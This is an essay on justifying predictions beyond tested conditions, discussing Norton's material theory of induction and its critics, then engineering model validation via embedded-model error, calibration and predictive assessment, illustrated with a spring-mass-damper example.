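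The general rule ("some As are B, so all As are B") could be limited to As that are uniform, but nobody has explained what "uniform" means across all subjects, except as "such that the rule works". The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine suggested limiting the rule to natural kinds, categories such as "green" that reflect real divisions in nature, which would also exclude Goodman's "grue". As Norton points out, scientists identify natural kinds using their current theories, so this restriction depends on particular facts too.

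Even for a single substance, some properties generalise and others don't. Marie Curie had only specks of radium chloride, yet she inferred that all its crystals would have the same form. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) traces her confidence to nineteenth-century crystallographers' discovery that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. No similar fact holds for size, so she had no reason to infer that all radium chloride crystals are that small.

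Norton also gives a general argument. As Hume pointed out, an inductive conclusion can be false even when its premises are true. Anyone who draws the conclusion is therefore making a factual assumption that the world is not one where the premises are true and the conclusion false. Norton then argues that no single fact could support inductions on every subject. The Uniformity Principle, the obvious candidate, fails because nature varies in most respects. The principle is false if it covers every respect, and useless if it covers only some unspecified respects.

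The first half of this argument seems right. The second half is less secure, because Norton concedes that it is hard to show directly that every possible rule fails. He examines a sample of the best-known rules and finds that each is too vague, too permissive, or, once repaired, specific to one subject. So his case against general rules is itself an induction from the rules he has examined to the rest. These failures are a good reason to expect that other rules fail too, but they don't rule out an exception.

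### A fact that licenses an extrapolation

Galileo's work on falling bodies shows how a fact can support a prediction far outside the tested range. A body falls distances in the ratios 1, 3, 5, 7 in successive equal intervals of time. Those four numbers alone could continue in any way. For example, the next number is 9 in the sequence of odd numbers, but 2 in the decimal expansion of 359/2645, which also begins with 1, 3, 5, 7.

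Galileo knew something else, which Norton thinks was enough to settle the matter. The ratios come out the same whatever unit of time one uses. If each new interval is twice as long, the distances are 1 + 3 = 4, then 5 + 7 = 12, then 9 + 11 = 20, and these are again in the ratios 1, 3, 5. Very few laws have this property. If $d(t)$ is the distance fallen during interval number $t$, the only ones are

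$$d(t) \propto t^p - (t-1)^p$$

where $p$ is a positive number. A single measured ratio then fixes $p$. Since $d(2)/d(1) = 3$, we have $2^p - 1 = 3$, so $p = 2$ and $d(t)$ is proportional to $2t - 1$, which gives the odd numbers without end. Two measured distances and one fact determine the whole series. They also exclude a law that follows the odd numbers up to some height and then bends, because the bend would make the ratios depend on the unit.

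The same reasoning fails for the softball. In the drag model used earlier for the tower, the ball falls 4.8 m in the first second and 13.5 m in the next, a ratio of 2.8. In intervals of two seconds, it falls 18.3 m and then 44.0 m, a ratio of 2.4. Air resistance makes the ratio depend on the unit of time, so Galileo's extrapolation doesn't apply, and an engineer could have known this before dropping a ball from 100 m.

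### Why Hume's problem is supposed to disappear

Twentieth-century philosophers restated Hume's argument as a challenge to justify a rule of inference. Using a rule to justify itself proves nothing, because bad rules can pass the same test. Wesley Salmon gave the example of a psychic who looks into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing works and sees that it does. If a second rule is used to justify the first, the second needs justifying as well, and so on without end.

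Norton responds that this challenge depends on there being a universal rule of induction, and that there isn't one. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2025), a summary of his 2024 book of the same name, he argues that nobody can state the problem within the material theory. The theory also has a practical attraction, because a chemist can investigate whether a substance is an element, while there is no obvious way to investigate how reliable "some As are B, so all As are B" is in general. Norton describes this as moving the risk of an induction from the rule to a fact, where people can assess and sometimes reduce it.

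But chemists learned by induction that bismuth is an element and that samples of an element are alike. Several critics have therefore argued that Hume's problem arises again for the facts that are meant to justify each prediction.

### Ever more general facts, and the first induction

Schurz, who defends meta-induction, and Thorn argue that each fact will need a more general one to support it. A generalisation about bismuth would need a fact about all elements, which would need a fact about all matter, and the series would end only at something like the Uniformity Principle.

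In a draft chapter on the problem of induction, Norton replies that scientific support doesn't have this structure. Archaeologists use historical records to calibrate radiocarbon dating, and they use radiocarbon dating to check dates from historical methods. Neither is more general than the other. He also considers the claim that perpetual motion is impossible, which rests on the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued for conservation using many examples, including falling weights, steam engines, melting ice and batteries. James Joule, for instance, had measured how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces. The support for conservation of energy comes from ordinary results like these, most of them less general than the law itself.

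This refutes the claim that the facts must become more and more general, but it doesn't explain how anyone made the first induction. Kelly (2010) raises this objection in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*. He considers people just before they acquired their first inductive knowledge, when they knew only what they had observed and what followed from it deductively. To go further, they needed a material postulate that they already knew. But every postulate Norton had offered as an example was something people had learned through earlier inductions.

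In 2003 Norton suggested that the chain of support might end in "brute facts of experience". He later called this speculation inconsequential and gave a better answer, that investigators can begin with a provisional hypothesis. They suppose the fact they need, draw the inference, and take on what he calls an inductive debt. They discharge the debt by finding independent support for the hypothesis. If they can't find any, they have to give up the inference.

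Ancient astronomers couldn't measure the distances to the planets. Those who followed Ptolemy inferred them from the hypothesis that the spheres carrying the planets fit together without gaps. Astronomers never found independent support for this hypothesis, so the distances inferred from it lost their justification. Distances could also be inferred from Copernicus's hypothesis that the planets circle the Sun, and Newton's mechanics later gave that hypothesis independent support.

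Norton compares the process to building an arch. Neither side of an arch can stand alone, so builders hold the stones up with a temporary frame, known as centring. Once the last stone is in place, they remove the frame and the two sides hold each other up. A provisional hypothesis is like a stone that still needs the frame, and a mature science is like the finished arch.

On Norton's view, scientists can get from observations to laws without first knowing a general principle, by adopting a hypothesis provisionally and finding support for it later. Kelly could still ask what justifies the inference that provides this later support. Norton answers that this inference may use further provisional hypotheses, and that none remains provisional once each has support from the others. His reply to Kelly therefore depends on whether mutual support gives hypotheses any justification.

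### Can two claims support each other?

In a 2025 review of Norton's book, the philosopher Julien Tricard argued that a claim can support another only if it already has support itself, which is impossible if the support runs in a circle. Tricard drew on work in metaphysics about what it is for one fact to hold because of another. Norton (2025) replies that he has much more confidence in the material theory than in that metaphysics. He thinks a circle does harm only if it produces a contradiction or leaves something undetermined. Scientists deal with a contradiction by revising their claims, and with indeterminacy by collecting more evidence or, if no evidence could ever settle the matter, by treating it as a convention.

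Norton (2026) makes a better argument from Newton's work on the planets, in answer to a later set of commentators. Given the observed positions of the planets, one can infer that a planet moving in an ellipse is attracted to the Sun by a force that falls with the square of the distance. One can also infer the ellipse from the force, though Norton notes that the force allows some other curves too. But each claim also has independent support. Johannes Kepler's study of planetary positions supports the ellipses, and his separate law relating the planets' periods to their distances supports the force. Either claim could have failed when tested against its own evidence, and neither did. There is no such independent evidence for a crystal ball whose reliability is supported only by its own predictions.

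Circular justification is harder to defend when it covers a whole body of knowledge. A sceptic could copy all of present science and add to every law the clause "until 2050, and differently afterwards". The parts of the copy would support one another as well as the originals do and would agree with every observation so far. Norton argues that rival systems can't remain equally well supported for long, because a system that gains even a small advantage from new evidence has more facts to reason with, which increases its advantage. But no evidence before 2050 could favour either present science or the copy. Norton could reply, correctly, that no fact known to science suggests a change in 2050, but many supposed facts within the copy do suggest one. Hume's problem thus seems to remain for whole bodies of knowledge, even if Norton has removed it for single inferences within them.

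Tricard also asked how a finite amount of experience can support laws of infinite scope, and proposed that some metaphysical principle must help. Norton answers that scientists can instead use a provisional hypothesis of infinite scope, provided they later find support for it. This avoids the need for such a principle, but the support again comes from the rest of the science, so the reply is no stronger than his defence of circular justification.

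Raphael Scholl, a later commentator, wanted more assurance that no unsupported claim is hidden somewhere in the network. Norton grants that no single person could check. He argues instead that ambitious scientists have reason to look for such a claim, since whoever found one could hope to become the next Einstein, and that mature sciences have long withstood this kind of attack. This appeal to past record is decent evidence, but it applies only to mature sciences, and many predictive models include parts that still rest on provisional hypotheses.

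### What evidence supports when a model succeeds

Norton describes support as a relation between propositions, which are true or false, but most models are neither. The drag model, for example, treats a softball as a smooth sphere with one fixed drag coefficient, though nobody believes a softball is exactly like that.

Barroso Rojo (2023), in *A Framework for Inductive Reasoning in Model-Based Science*, objects to this focus on propositions. She argues that it leaves Norton with an infinite regress and doesn't fit the way scientists reason with models, and she recommends an approach based on the work of the Victorian philosopher of science William Whewell. In the 2025 exchange, she proposed that the theory should treat models as what evidence supports. Norton rejects the charge of regress for the reasons already given, but concedes that he doesn't know what it means for evidence to support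 a model.

Norton's example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons jump between certain fixed orbits around the nucleus. The model accounted for many regularities in the light that atoms emit and absorb. But it can't be true, because it assumed that the orbits were stable, which contradicts the classical physics that Bohr also used in it. Norton thinks the evidence supported more than the model's usefulness for prediction, because later quantum theory confirmed the energies Bohr had assigned to the orbits, though it did away with the orbits themselves. He asks which part of the model deserved support before that later theory existed, and he leaves the question open.

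The difficulty matters in practice because a user may need the part of a model that is wrong. For hydrogen in its lowest state, Bohr's model gives the right energy, but it gives the electron one unit of orbital angular momentum when the correct value is zero. Someone who had checked the model only against the colours of hydrogen's light would have found no error.

Part of the difficulty goes away if one asks whether the model is good enough for a stated use instead of whether it is true. The claim "the drag model gives drop times to within 0.1 seconds for these three balls, up to 60 m" is true or false, and measurements can support it. The National Research Council committee wants anyone who calls a model "validated" to make a limited claim of this kind. But a claim limited to 60 m gives no reason to trust the model at 100 m. To justify that trust, one has to know which of the model's assumptions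 are responsible for its success and whether they still hold for the higher drop.

### Facts that the modeller doesn't know

The third contributor in 2025, Job de Grefte, asked what the theory implies about justified belief. Norton had written that material postulates justify an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of them. De Grefte takes this to imply externalism, the view that facts outside a person's awareness can make a belief justified. Norton takes no position. He says he is describing logical support between propositions, and he finds theories of belief too vague for rigorous analysis.

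Other critics object to Norton's separation of the logic of an inference from the beliefs of the person drawing it. Kelly argues that the person must know, or at least reasonably believe, the fact that licenses the inference. Otherwise induction would be justified simply because the world happened to suit it, and Hume's problem would have been easy to solve. Ruth Weintraub makes a similar point about bismuth. If people had good reason to think that bismuth wasn't an element, they wouldn't be justified in generalising its melting point, even though it is an element. Norton says that the fault would lie in their beliefs, not in the logic.

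He is entitled to restrict his subject, but someone making a decision needs the part he leaves out. Suppose a softball's drag coefficient does in fact stay constant throughout a fall from 100 m. Then the facts support the drag model's prediction. But an engineer who has never checked whether the coefficient stays constant should not rely on that prediction, because for all she knows the drag crisis begins at 61 m.

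### Snowy winters and a warming trend

Norton uses an example about snow to distinguish two ways a prediction can fail. Every past winter in some town has been snowy, so people there expect snow next winter. If the climate is stable, their prediction is reasonable even if it turns out to be false. If the climate is warming, the facts no longer justify the prediction, even though the record of past winters is the same.

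A warming trend is also a pattern in past data, so one may ask why it should continue when the snow may not. Barroso Rojo suggested that Norton must be relying here on some principle of regularity in addition to the facts. Norton denies this and says that the specific findings of climate science, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collects in its reports, justify projecting the trend. Extending the temperature curve with a ruler might give a similar number for the next decade, but that prediction would have no such support. The findings also indicate when the trend should change. If climate scientists attribute the warming to rising greenhouse gases, their findings don't support extending the same line into a future where the gases have stopped rising.

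### Which facts are enough?

In the climate example, Norton also leaves it to others to say which findings in those long reports support the projection, and how strongly. He accepts that little can be said in general about what licensing facts are like. When another commentator, Agnes Bolinska, asked him what the large-scale structure of inductive inference is, he answered that it is a tangled network with no simple formula, and that the only way to confirm that it is sound is to check it part by part.

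The theory mostly helps a modeller decide what to investigate. Nobody knows how to investigate directly whether a model can be trusted at 100 m, but an engineer can use a wind tunnel to find out whether a softball's drag coefficient changes between 25 and 28 metres per second, without dropping anything from 100 m. In the case of the noTC weather networks, a user following the theory would have checked the training data instead of the scores.

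Occasionally a fact can be proved sufficient to justify a prediction, as in Galileo's case, where anyone can check the proof, but most facts that modellers use are less exact. The "generally" in the claim about elements has no number attached, and Norton provides no method for turning such facts into an error band. His view does apply to the bands that people already calculate, because he holds that a probability, like any other inference, needs a fact to license it, such as the fact that someone drew the sample at random. Known timing errors may license part of the softball's band, but they don't license any figure for the chance that a new ball behaves differently.

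Sometimes hardly any facts are available. Kelly cites Marc Lange's work on episodes in astronomy and ecology in which scientists with almost no theory to guide them extended a pattern to new cases. Lange judges that they were right to do so. Norton can accurately describe these scientists as working with provisional hypotheses, but such hypotheses still need independent support, and people may have to act on a prediction, for example by opening a bridge, before anyone finds that support.

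A modeller can't tell from the theory whether she has all the facts she needs. An engineer could establish the softball's weight and width and the density of the air, confirm that drag grows with the square of the speed, and still get the time wrong because she hadn't thought of the seams.

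## The view that tested parts justify predictions about the whole

Engineers who build large simulations can say which facts are enough to justify a prediction, at least for some models. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) ask "what entitles us to make such predictions?" and find part of the answer in how people build models of physical systems. Such a model combines theory that nobody doubts for the case in hand, such as the conservation of energy, with less certain formulas for whatever the theory leaves open, such as friction or the stiffness of a material. Oliver and colleagues call each formula an embedded model and the combination a composite model. In their view, engineers can apply the theory to situations nobody has observed, provided that each embedded model stays within the range where people have tested it.

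### A new building made of familiar steel

Their example is a tower unlike any that exists. The engineers designing it want to know the stress at one of its joints in a strong, steady wind. They can rely on Newton's laws, which require the forces on every part of the tower to balance. But this usually isn't enough to determine the stresses, so the engineers also need a formula for how steel responds to being stretched or squeezed. The usual one is linear elasticity, in which stress is proportional to strain, the change in a piece's length divided by its original length.

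A 3 m steel column that shortens by 1.5 mm has a strain of 0.0005, the same as a 100 mm laboratory bar that shortens by 0.05 mm. If technicians have tested the steel at that strain, the column is within the formula's tested range, even though nobody has built the tower.

In symbols, the reliable theory is

$$\mathcal{R}(u, \tau; r) = 0$$

Here $r$ describes the overall situation, such as the tower's shape and the wind load, and $u$ is the state of the system, in this case how far each point has moved. The theory also needs $\tau$, the stress, but doesn't supply it. The embedded model fills the gap approximately:

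$$\tau \approx \tau_m(u; s, \theta)$$

The parameters $\theta$ come from calibration (the stiffness of the steel, for example), and $s$ stands for any other conditions that affect the steel, such as its temperature. Two more equations give the quantities that people can measure, $y$, and the quantity of interest, $q$:

$$y = \mathcal{Y}(u, \tau; r), \qquad q = \mathcal{Q}(u, \tau; r)$$

In the example, $y$ might be the sway of a roof and $q$ the stress at the joint. The argument depends on the difference between $r$ and the conditions that affect the embedded model. A new floor plan changes $r$, but the steel responds only to its local strain and temperature. The engineers can therefore solve the model and check whether the strain at every point is within the tested range. If the strain at one corner reaches 0.004, where ordinary structural steel has begun to deform permanently, the formula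 is out of range there, even if the building looks conventional.

This improves on asking whether a new case resembles the old ones overall, because it replaces one vague question with several that people can investigate. However, someone still has to decide which conditions matter to each part. Strain and temperature may be enough for a steel column in a steady wind, but under repeated gusts the number of times the column has been loaded also matters, because metal fatigues. An engineer who left this out could find every strain within the tested range and still predict the column's behaviour wrongly. Goodman's problem of which resemblances count therefore arises again for each component. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right variables for some embedded models is a difficult research problem.

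### Correcting the output or correcting the part

Real steel and real joints never behave exactly as a formula implies, so some model discrepancy remains even at the best parameter values. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed an influential way to deal with it, which is to add a correction to the model's output:

$$y = \mathcal{Y}(u, \tau_m; r) + \delta_y(r; \alpha)$$

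The correction $\delta_y$ is a flexible random function, and $\alpha$ is a set of numbers that control its size and smoothness. Analysts estimate $\alpha$ and $\theta$ together from measurements of $y$.

Suppose the model makes the roofs of several existing buildings sway 5 mm too little. Adding 5 mm may work well for the roofs of similar buildings, but nobody can add 5 mm to a stress. Engineers could write a separate correction for the stress,

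$$q = \mathcal{Q}(u, \tau_m; r) + \delta_q(r; \beta)$$

but to estimate $\beta$ they would need measurements of the stress at the joint, and if they had those they wouldn't need the prediction. They couldn't test $\delta_q$ either. Nor can they work it out from $\delta_y$, because the missing 5 mm might come from softer steel, slipping bolts or a tilting foundation, and each of these has different consequences for the joint.

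Oliver and colleagues put the error where they think it arises, inside the embedded model. They replace $\tau_m$ with $\tau_m + \epsilon_m$, where $\epsilon_m$ is a random term that represents what the formula gets wrong:

$$\mathcal{R}(u, \tau_m + \epsilon_m; r) = 0$$
$$y = \mathcal{Y}(u, \tau_m + \epsilon_m; r), \qquad q = \mathcal{Q}(u, \tau_m + \epsilon_m; r)$$

The same $\epsilon_m$ now appears in all three equations. If the steel is softer than the formula implies, the force balance determines how much the sway and the stress each change. Engineers can therefore use measurements of sway to learn about $\epsilon_m$, then use the result to predict the stress, which they have never measured.

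The argument is sound for a quantity that nobody has measured, but it doesn't rule out transferring a correction for the same quantity to a new system. The National Research Council committee describes a case where this worked. Engineers drove a car seven times over a test track with potholes and compared the measured forces on its suspension with a computer model's predictions. They estimated the discrepancy and assumed that it would be the same proportion of the force for a new type of vehicle. When they later drove the new vehicle over the track, the corrected predictions were considerably more accurate than those of the model alone. The assumption was reasonable because the vehicles were similar enough to share the same computer representation.

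Placing the error inside the model also has a weakness, since it works only to the extent that the engineers already know which part is at fault. If the foundation is tilting and they place the error in the model of the steel, they may match the sway perfectly and still get the stress wrong. The National Research Council committee warns that embedding a discrepancy is "not a panacea", partly because a poor parameter value combined with a compensating discrepancy can fit the data as well as a good value.

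### Calibration, validation and predictive assessment

Oliver and colleagues divide the work into three steps. Calibration uses Bayes' theorem to combine what engineers believed beforehand with the data $Y$:

$$p(\theta, \alpha \mid Y) \propto p(\theta, \alpha)\, L(\theta, \alpha; Y)$$

The term $p(\theta, \alpha)$ is the prior, the probability the engineers gave each set of values before seeing the data. (In the embedded approach, $\alpha$ now describes $\epsilon_m$.) The likelihood $L$ is how probable those values make the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the updated probabilities, called the posterior. Calibration finds the values that fit the data best, but even those may fit poorly.

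Validation checks whether it is. The usual practice is to ask whether the output is close enough to the measurements, with an expert deciding what "close" means. Oliver and colleagues ask instead whether the data are a plausible outcome of the model together with all its stated uncertainties. Their measure, $\gamma$, works like this. List the values that the measurement could have taken, from the most probable to the least. Add up their probabilities until the list reaches the value that was actually measured, and $\gamma$ is the probability left over. For a bell-shaped distribution, a measurement two standard deviations from the centre has a $\gamma$ of about 0.05. Below some threshold, such as 0.05 or 0.01, they reject the model together with its uncertainties. (They measure probability relative to a reference distribution, so that the verdict doesn't depend on whether someone records,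 say, the frequency of a vibration or its period.)

Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, since it means only that nobody has yet found a conflict with the data. The last step, predictive assessment, is to check whether the tests were relevant to the prediction. Engineers vary each parameter and embedded model to see how much the quantity of interest changes and whether the test data would have changed too. If the prediction depends heavily on a parameter and the tests don't, the prediction is only as reliable as the engineers' prior beliefs about that parameter. Relying on those beliefs is acceptable for the speed of light but not for the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction. Engineers must also confirm that every embedded model stays within its tested range and that the final uncertainty is small enough for the decision.

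Predictive assessment is the most valuable part of the proposal because it addresses the weakness of relying only on a model's record of passed tests. Many of those tests may have had no bearing on the next prediction, and a sensitivity analysis can reveal this. But the analysis works by varying the model, so it covers only the parts the model includes.

### From test bars to whole systems

A complex system has many embedded models, and engineers usually arrange their tests in a hierarchy, often drawn as a pyramid. Simple experiments, such as pulling on a steel bar, form the base and each involve a single embedded model. They are cheap and well controlled, and engineers can do many of them, so they provide the best data for calibration. Experiments further up combine several embedded models. They cost more and are harder to measure, which makes them less useful for calibration, but they are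 essential for checking whether the parts work together. Tests at the top use systems like the target or, if possible, the target itself.

The National Research Council committee contrasts two ways to judge a model. The "predictive" approach compares the model's output with measurements of the real process. The "logical" approach is to show that every element of the model is correct and that the elements fit together correctly, which implies that the predictions are accurate. Only the logical approach is available when there are no measurements of the whole, as with a spacecraft's heat shield. The reasoning is valid, but the premise that the elements fit together correctly is usually the hardest to support, because testing it requires experiments near the top of the pyramid, where data are scarce. The committee notes that the formulas connecting processes therefore tend to be tested less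 rigorously than the formulas for each process alone.

Even when the parts fit together properly, their errors can add up. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that the error of an assembled simulation may be unacceptable even if each submodel's error is acceptable. It recommends measuring how much each submodel's error affects the final output while keeping every submodel's inputs within the range in which it was tested.

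How fast the errors add up depends on whether they are related. The National Research Council committee considers a system that fails if any one of its 15 components fails, where each component's probability of failure is between 0.002 and 0.007. The system's probability of failure is 0.03 if all 15 components are at the low end of that range and 0.10 if all are at the high end. If the 15 probabilities vary independently and evenly over the range, high and low values largely cancel, and a 95% interval for the system is only about 0.055 to 0.076. But this narrower interval is wrong if all the components came from one faulty batch. Testing the components one at a time doesn't show whether their faults have a common cause.

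A part may also behave differently inside the whole. Suppose a building rests on rubber bearings that are stiffer when squeezed quickly. A laboratory test that squeezes them slowly won't show this. A test on a complete building could, but only if engineers measure something that depends strongly on the bearings. If they measure the strain in a beam on the top floor, the results of both tests may match the predictions even though the formula for the bearings is wrong. Oliver and colleagues therefore want at least some tests that are both close to the target and sensitive to the embedded model. They leave it to people who know the system to judge what counts as close.

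### A spring, a mass and a damper

Oliver and colleagues demonstrate their method on a mass attached to a spring and a damper, a device that resists motion by forcing something through a fluid. Newton's second law is the reliable theory:

$$m\ddot{x} = f_s + f_d$$

Here $x$ is the position of the mass $m$, a dot means a rate of change (so $\dot{x}$ is velocity and $\ddot{x}$ is acceleration), and $f_s$ and $f_d$ are the forces from the spring and the damper. The embedded models are the simplest available. The spring pulls in proportion to distance, $f_s = -kx$, and the damper resists in proportion to velocity, $f_d = -c\dot{x}$. Together they give

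$$m\ddot{x} + c\dot{x} + kx = 0$$

Someone pulls the mass to $x = 4$, lets go, and measures its position at eight later times, once with a mass of 1 and once with a mass of 2. The measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. The task is to predict the maximum velocity of a mass of 5, which is outside the tested range, from data that include no velocity measurements.

The researchers generated the data from a system of their own, so they knew the truth. In that system, the damper's fluid heats up as it dissipates energy and cools towards its surroundings, and its resistance depends on its temperature $T$:

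$$c(T) = e^{20/T - 1}, \qquad \dot{T} = c(T)\,\dot{x}^2 - (T - 20)$$

The damping coefficient $c$ is 1 at the starting temperature of 20 and falls as the fluid warms. The true value of $k$ is 3. The researchers then imagined modellers who don't know these equations and differ in what they know about the damper.

The first modeller is confident that both embedded models are accurate and that only the values of $k$ and $c$ are unknown. Calibration on the data for a mass of 1 gives a $k$ of about 2.95 and a $c$ of about 0.8, both with very little uncertainty. But the calibrated model does not fit the data used to calibrate it. At times 2, 6 and 8, $\gamma$ is about one in a million or less, which for a bell-shaped distribution puts the measurement about five standard deviations from the prediction. No constant value of $c$ can reproduce the motion, because the real damping changed while the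 mass was moving.

With these values of $k$ and $c$, the model predicts a top speed of about 2.64 for a mass of 5. The true value is about 2.61, so the error is only about 1%. Oliver and colleagues reject the model anyway, because the confident modeller can't explain the misfit and so can't know whether it will be 1% or 50% for a different mass. This seems right, since an engineer who used the model would have got an accurate prediction only by luck.

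More measurements don't correct a model that has the wrong form. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2026) illustrates this by fitting a straight line to noisy data from a sine wave, using 15, 50 and then 250 points. As the data accumulate, the uncertainty from the standard Bayesian calculation shrinks around one line, although no straight line is correct. This uncertainty is only about which line fits best, so it doesn't include how far that line is from the true curve.

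Suppose a puzzled modeller trusts the spring but suspects the damper, without knowing what is wrong with it. This modeller treats $c$ as a quantity that varies, and estimates its typical value and spread from the data. The spread represents how much $c$ has to vary for the model to cover the measurements, so unlike the confident modeller's uncertainty about $c$, it would not shrink to nothing with enough data.

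Oliver and colleagues hold that this modeller still can't extrapolate, however well the model fits. The spread that covers the data for a mass of 1 might be too wide or far too narrow for a mass of 5. If the damper leaked a little with each swing, for example, a heavier mass would need a wider spread, because it keeps swinging for longer. The data for a mass of 2 might show the spread shrinking, but without a reason for the change, the modeller would only be extending a trend from two points.

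An informed modeller has the same equations and the same data, but has also noticed that the damper gets warm. The resistance of a fluid usually depends on its temperature, so this suggests why $c$ varies, and it also suggests how the variation should change with mass. If the damping is weak and the mass swings with amplitude $A$, its average squared velocity is $A^2k/(2m)$. The damper therefore turns motion into heat at an average rate of

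$$\frac{c\,k\,A^2}{2m}$$

Doubling the mass halves this rate. Since the damper also constantly loses heat to its surroundings, the fluid stays cooler when it heats more slowly, and $c$ varies less. So the spread from a mass of 1 should be wider than necessary for a mass of 5, making the prediction conservative.

This is a hypothesis, and the informed modeller has to test it. When calibrated on the data for a mass of 1, the model with a varying $c$ makes all of those data plausible, with $\gamma$ never below about 0.4. The same is true of the data for a mass of 2, which were not used in the calibration. When the modeller recalibrates the model using only the data for a mass of 2, the best-fitting standard deviation of $c$ falls by about 44%, from 0.041 to 0.023, as the hypothesis implies. The model passes these tests, and the modeller then uses it to predict a range for the maximum velocity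 of a mass of 5. The model gives the true value a reasonable probability.

Solving the equations of the true system confirms that the informed modeller had the right explanation. The fluid's temperature peaks at about 30 for a mass of 1, 27 for a mass of 2 and 24 for a mass of 5. The damping falls by about 28% with the smallest mass and about a sixth with the largest.

The argument also has a gap. A cooler damper varies less, but it also resists more on average. At a mass of 5, a constant $c$ of about 0.9 would give the true top speed, while the calibration on a mass of 1 puts $c$ near 0.8, more than two of the fitted standard deviations away. The hypothesis covered the width of the range but not its centre. The prediction still held because the damper has a fairly small effect on the top speed of a heavy mass. Changing $c$ from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers that speed by only about 2%. For a quantity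 that depended more on the damper, such as how far the mass still swings after a minute, the same reasoning could have produced a confident but wrong prediction.

The direction of the extrapolation also matters. For a mass of 0.5, the damper would heat up faster and $c$ would vary more, so the spread from a mass of 1 would be too narrow. Extrapolating to a mass of 5 was safer, even though 5 is much further from the tested masses, because there was reason to expect the error to shrink as the mass increased.

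In Norton's terms, the warm damper suggests a provisional hypothesis, and the data for a mass of 2 provide some independent support for it. That support is limited because it comes from one comparison between two masses, so the case for the hypothesis depends mostly on the argument about heat.

### Phenomena that nobody has recognised

Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their method is that it can't account for phenomena nobody has recognised. The composite model has no embedded model for such a phenomenon, and the quantity of interest may depend on it even though none of the test measurements do. Predictive assessment can't reveal the problem, because engineers can't vary a part that isn't in the model.

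Suppose a mass of 5 bends the rail that guides it and rubs against the rail's edge. No experiment with a mass of 1 or 2 would show any rubbing. The informed modeller could explain the damper perfectly, pass every check and still predict too high a speed. Only a test with a heavier mass, or an engineer who happened to think about the rail, would expose the mistake. This is one reason tests near the top of the pyramid are valuable even when they are too few and too noisy for calibration.

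The same limit applies to the reliable theory. The method takes the theory as given, and Oliver and colleagues accept that their checks may not detect errors in outside knowledge of this kind. The view is therefore an incomplete reply to Hume, because it assumes that Newton's laws hold in the new case. But it reduces how much they have to assume and identifies the assumptions that remain, which is a great help to engineers.

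Some models have no reliable part. In a model of an economy or an ecosystem, people may trust little besides simple accounting as much as they trust the conservation of energy. If nearly all of a model consists of embedded formulas, little remains to justify its extrapolations.

### Standards and methods in 2025 and 2026

In 2014, Oliver and colleagues wrote that to use the method widely, engineers still needed, among other things, general techniques for representing the errors in embedded models and better ways of defining each embedded model's tested range. Professional standards have made little progress on either since then. In its March 2026 catalogue of standards for checking simulations, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2026) describes its standard for fluid flow and heat transfer as a way to measure accuracy for a specified variable "at a specified validation point".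 No standard in the catalogue is devoted to extrapolation in general. The closest is a document on scaling, which helps engineers allow for differences between a small test facility and a real nuclear plant.

The ASME standards call for extra uncertainty or new experiments once a calculation goes beyond the tested region, according to *validation domain*, a guide from NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation. That is sensible advice, but it is hard to say how much uncertainty to add. In NAFEMS's *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), the validation specialist William Oberkampf explains that a model's accuracy varies even inside the region, because its approximations are better in some places than in others. He suggests estimating the error at each tested point and interpolating between the points. When asked how to tell whether a case just outside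 the region is close enough, he replies that with so many variables, one still has to ask what "close" means. He adds that engineers make predictions far from their data much more often than they think.

NASA's rules have moved somewhat towards judging individual predictions. In its revised standard for models and simulations, NASA (2024) added a required risk assessment and split its credibility assessment into one part for the model's capability and one for its results. A handbook that NASA (2026) approved in February explains how to apply the standard.

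Researchers have done more than the standards bodies. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) reports progress in estimating extrapolation error for hybrid models, which put less reliable components inside trustworthy physical equations. Purely learned models still lack reliable methods for estimating the error that comes from their structure, and people who accept such a model have to agree on subjective criteria. This is to be expected if the argument from tested parts is right, since a purely learned model has no reliable theory to support the extrapolation.

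Several methods from 2026 address the confusion between parameters and discrepancy. White and colleagues calibrate embedded corrections by rewarding predictions that give high probability to the data, which prevents the false certainty of the straight line fitted to a sine wave. In a simulation of a contaminant spreading through porous ground, their approach gave more realistic uncertainties and less biased parameters than the standard calculation. They describe the work as preliminary. *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) makes the correction depend on physical quantities that the model calculates, instead of on its inputs. For the binding energies of 885 atomic nuclei that the researchers had set aside, this reduced the typical error from 1.82 to 1.59 million electronvolts. The 13% improvement is useful, but it doesn't show how the correction would perform on nuclei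 very unlike those used to fit it.

Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes*, let the error inside an embedded model vary smoothly over space and time. Beyond the data, their predictions return to the range that the modellers assumed before they saw any measurements. This is honest, but the width of the range far from the data then reflects the modellers' opinion. To make the calculation manageable, they approximate the error with a limited number of mathematical building blocks, and they found that this makes the uncertainty shrink far from the data, where it should be largest. An engineer who didn't know this could think the predictions there were more certain than they are.

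The strongest claim of success comes from Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, who write that current calibration methods "largely fail" at reliable extrapolation. They blame the fact that the parameter value that fits best need not be the physically correct one. With a flexible enough correction, any value can be made to fit. Their remedy is to split the discrepancy $\delta$ into parts:

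$$\delta(x, \theta) = \alpha(x) + \beta(x)\,(\theta - \theta^p) + r(x, \theta)$$

$x$ stands for the experimental conditions and $\theta^p$ for the true physical value of the parameter. The function $\alpha(x)$ is the error that remains even at the true value, the middle term is the error from using a wrong value, and $r$ is the remainder. Li and Xiong tested the method on the mirrors in machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. It accurately predicted how the mirrors respond at temperatures far above those in the calibration data, and it did much better than existing methods.

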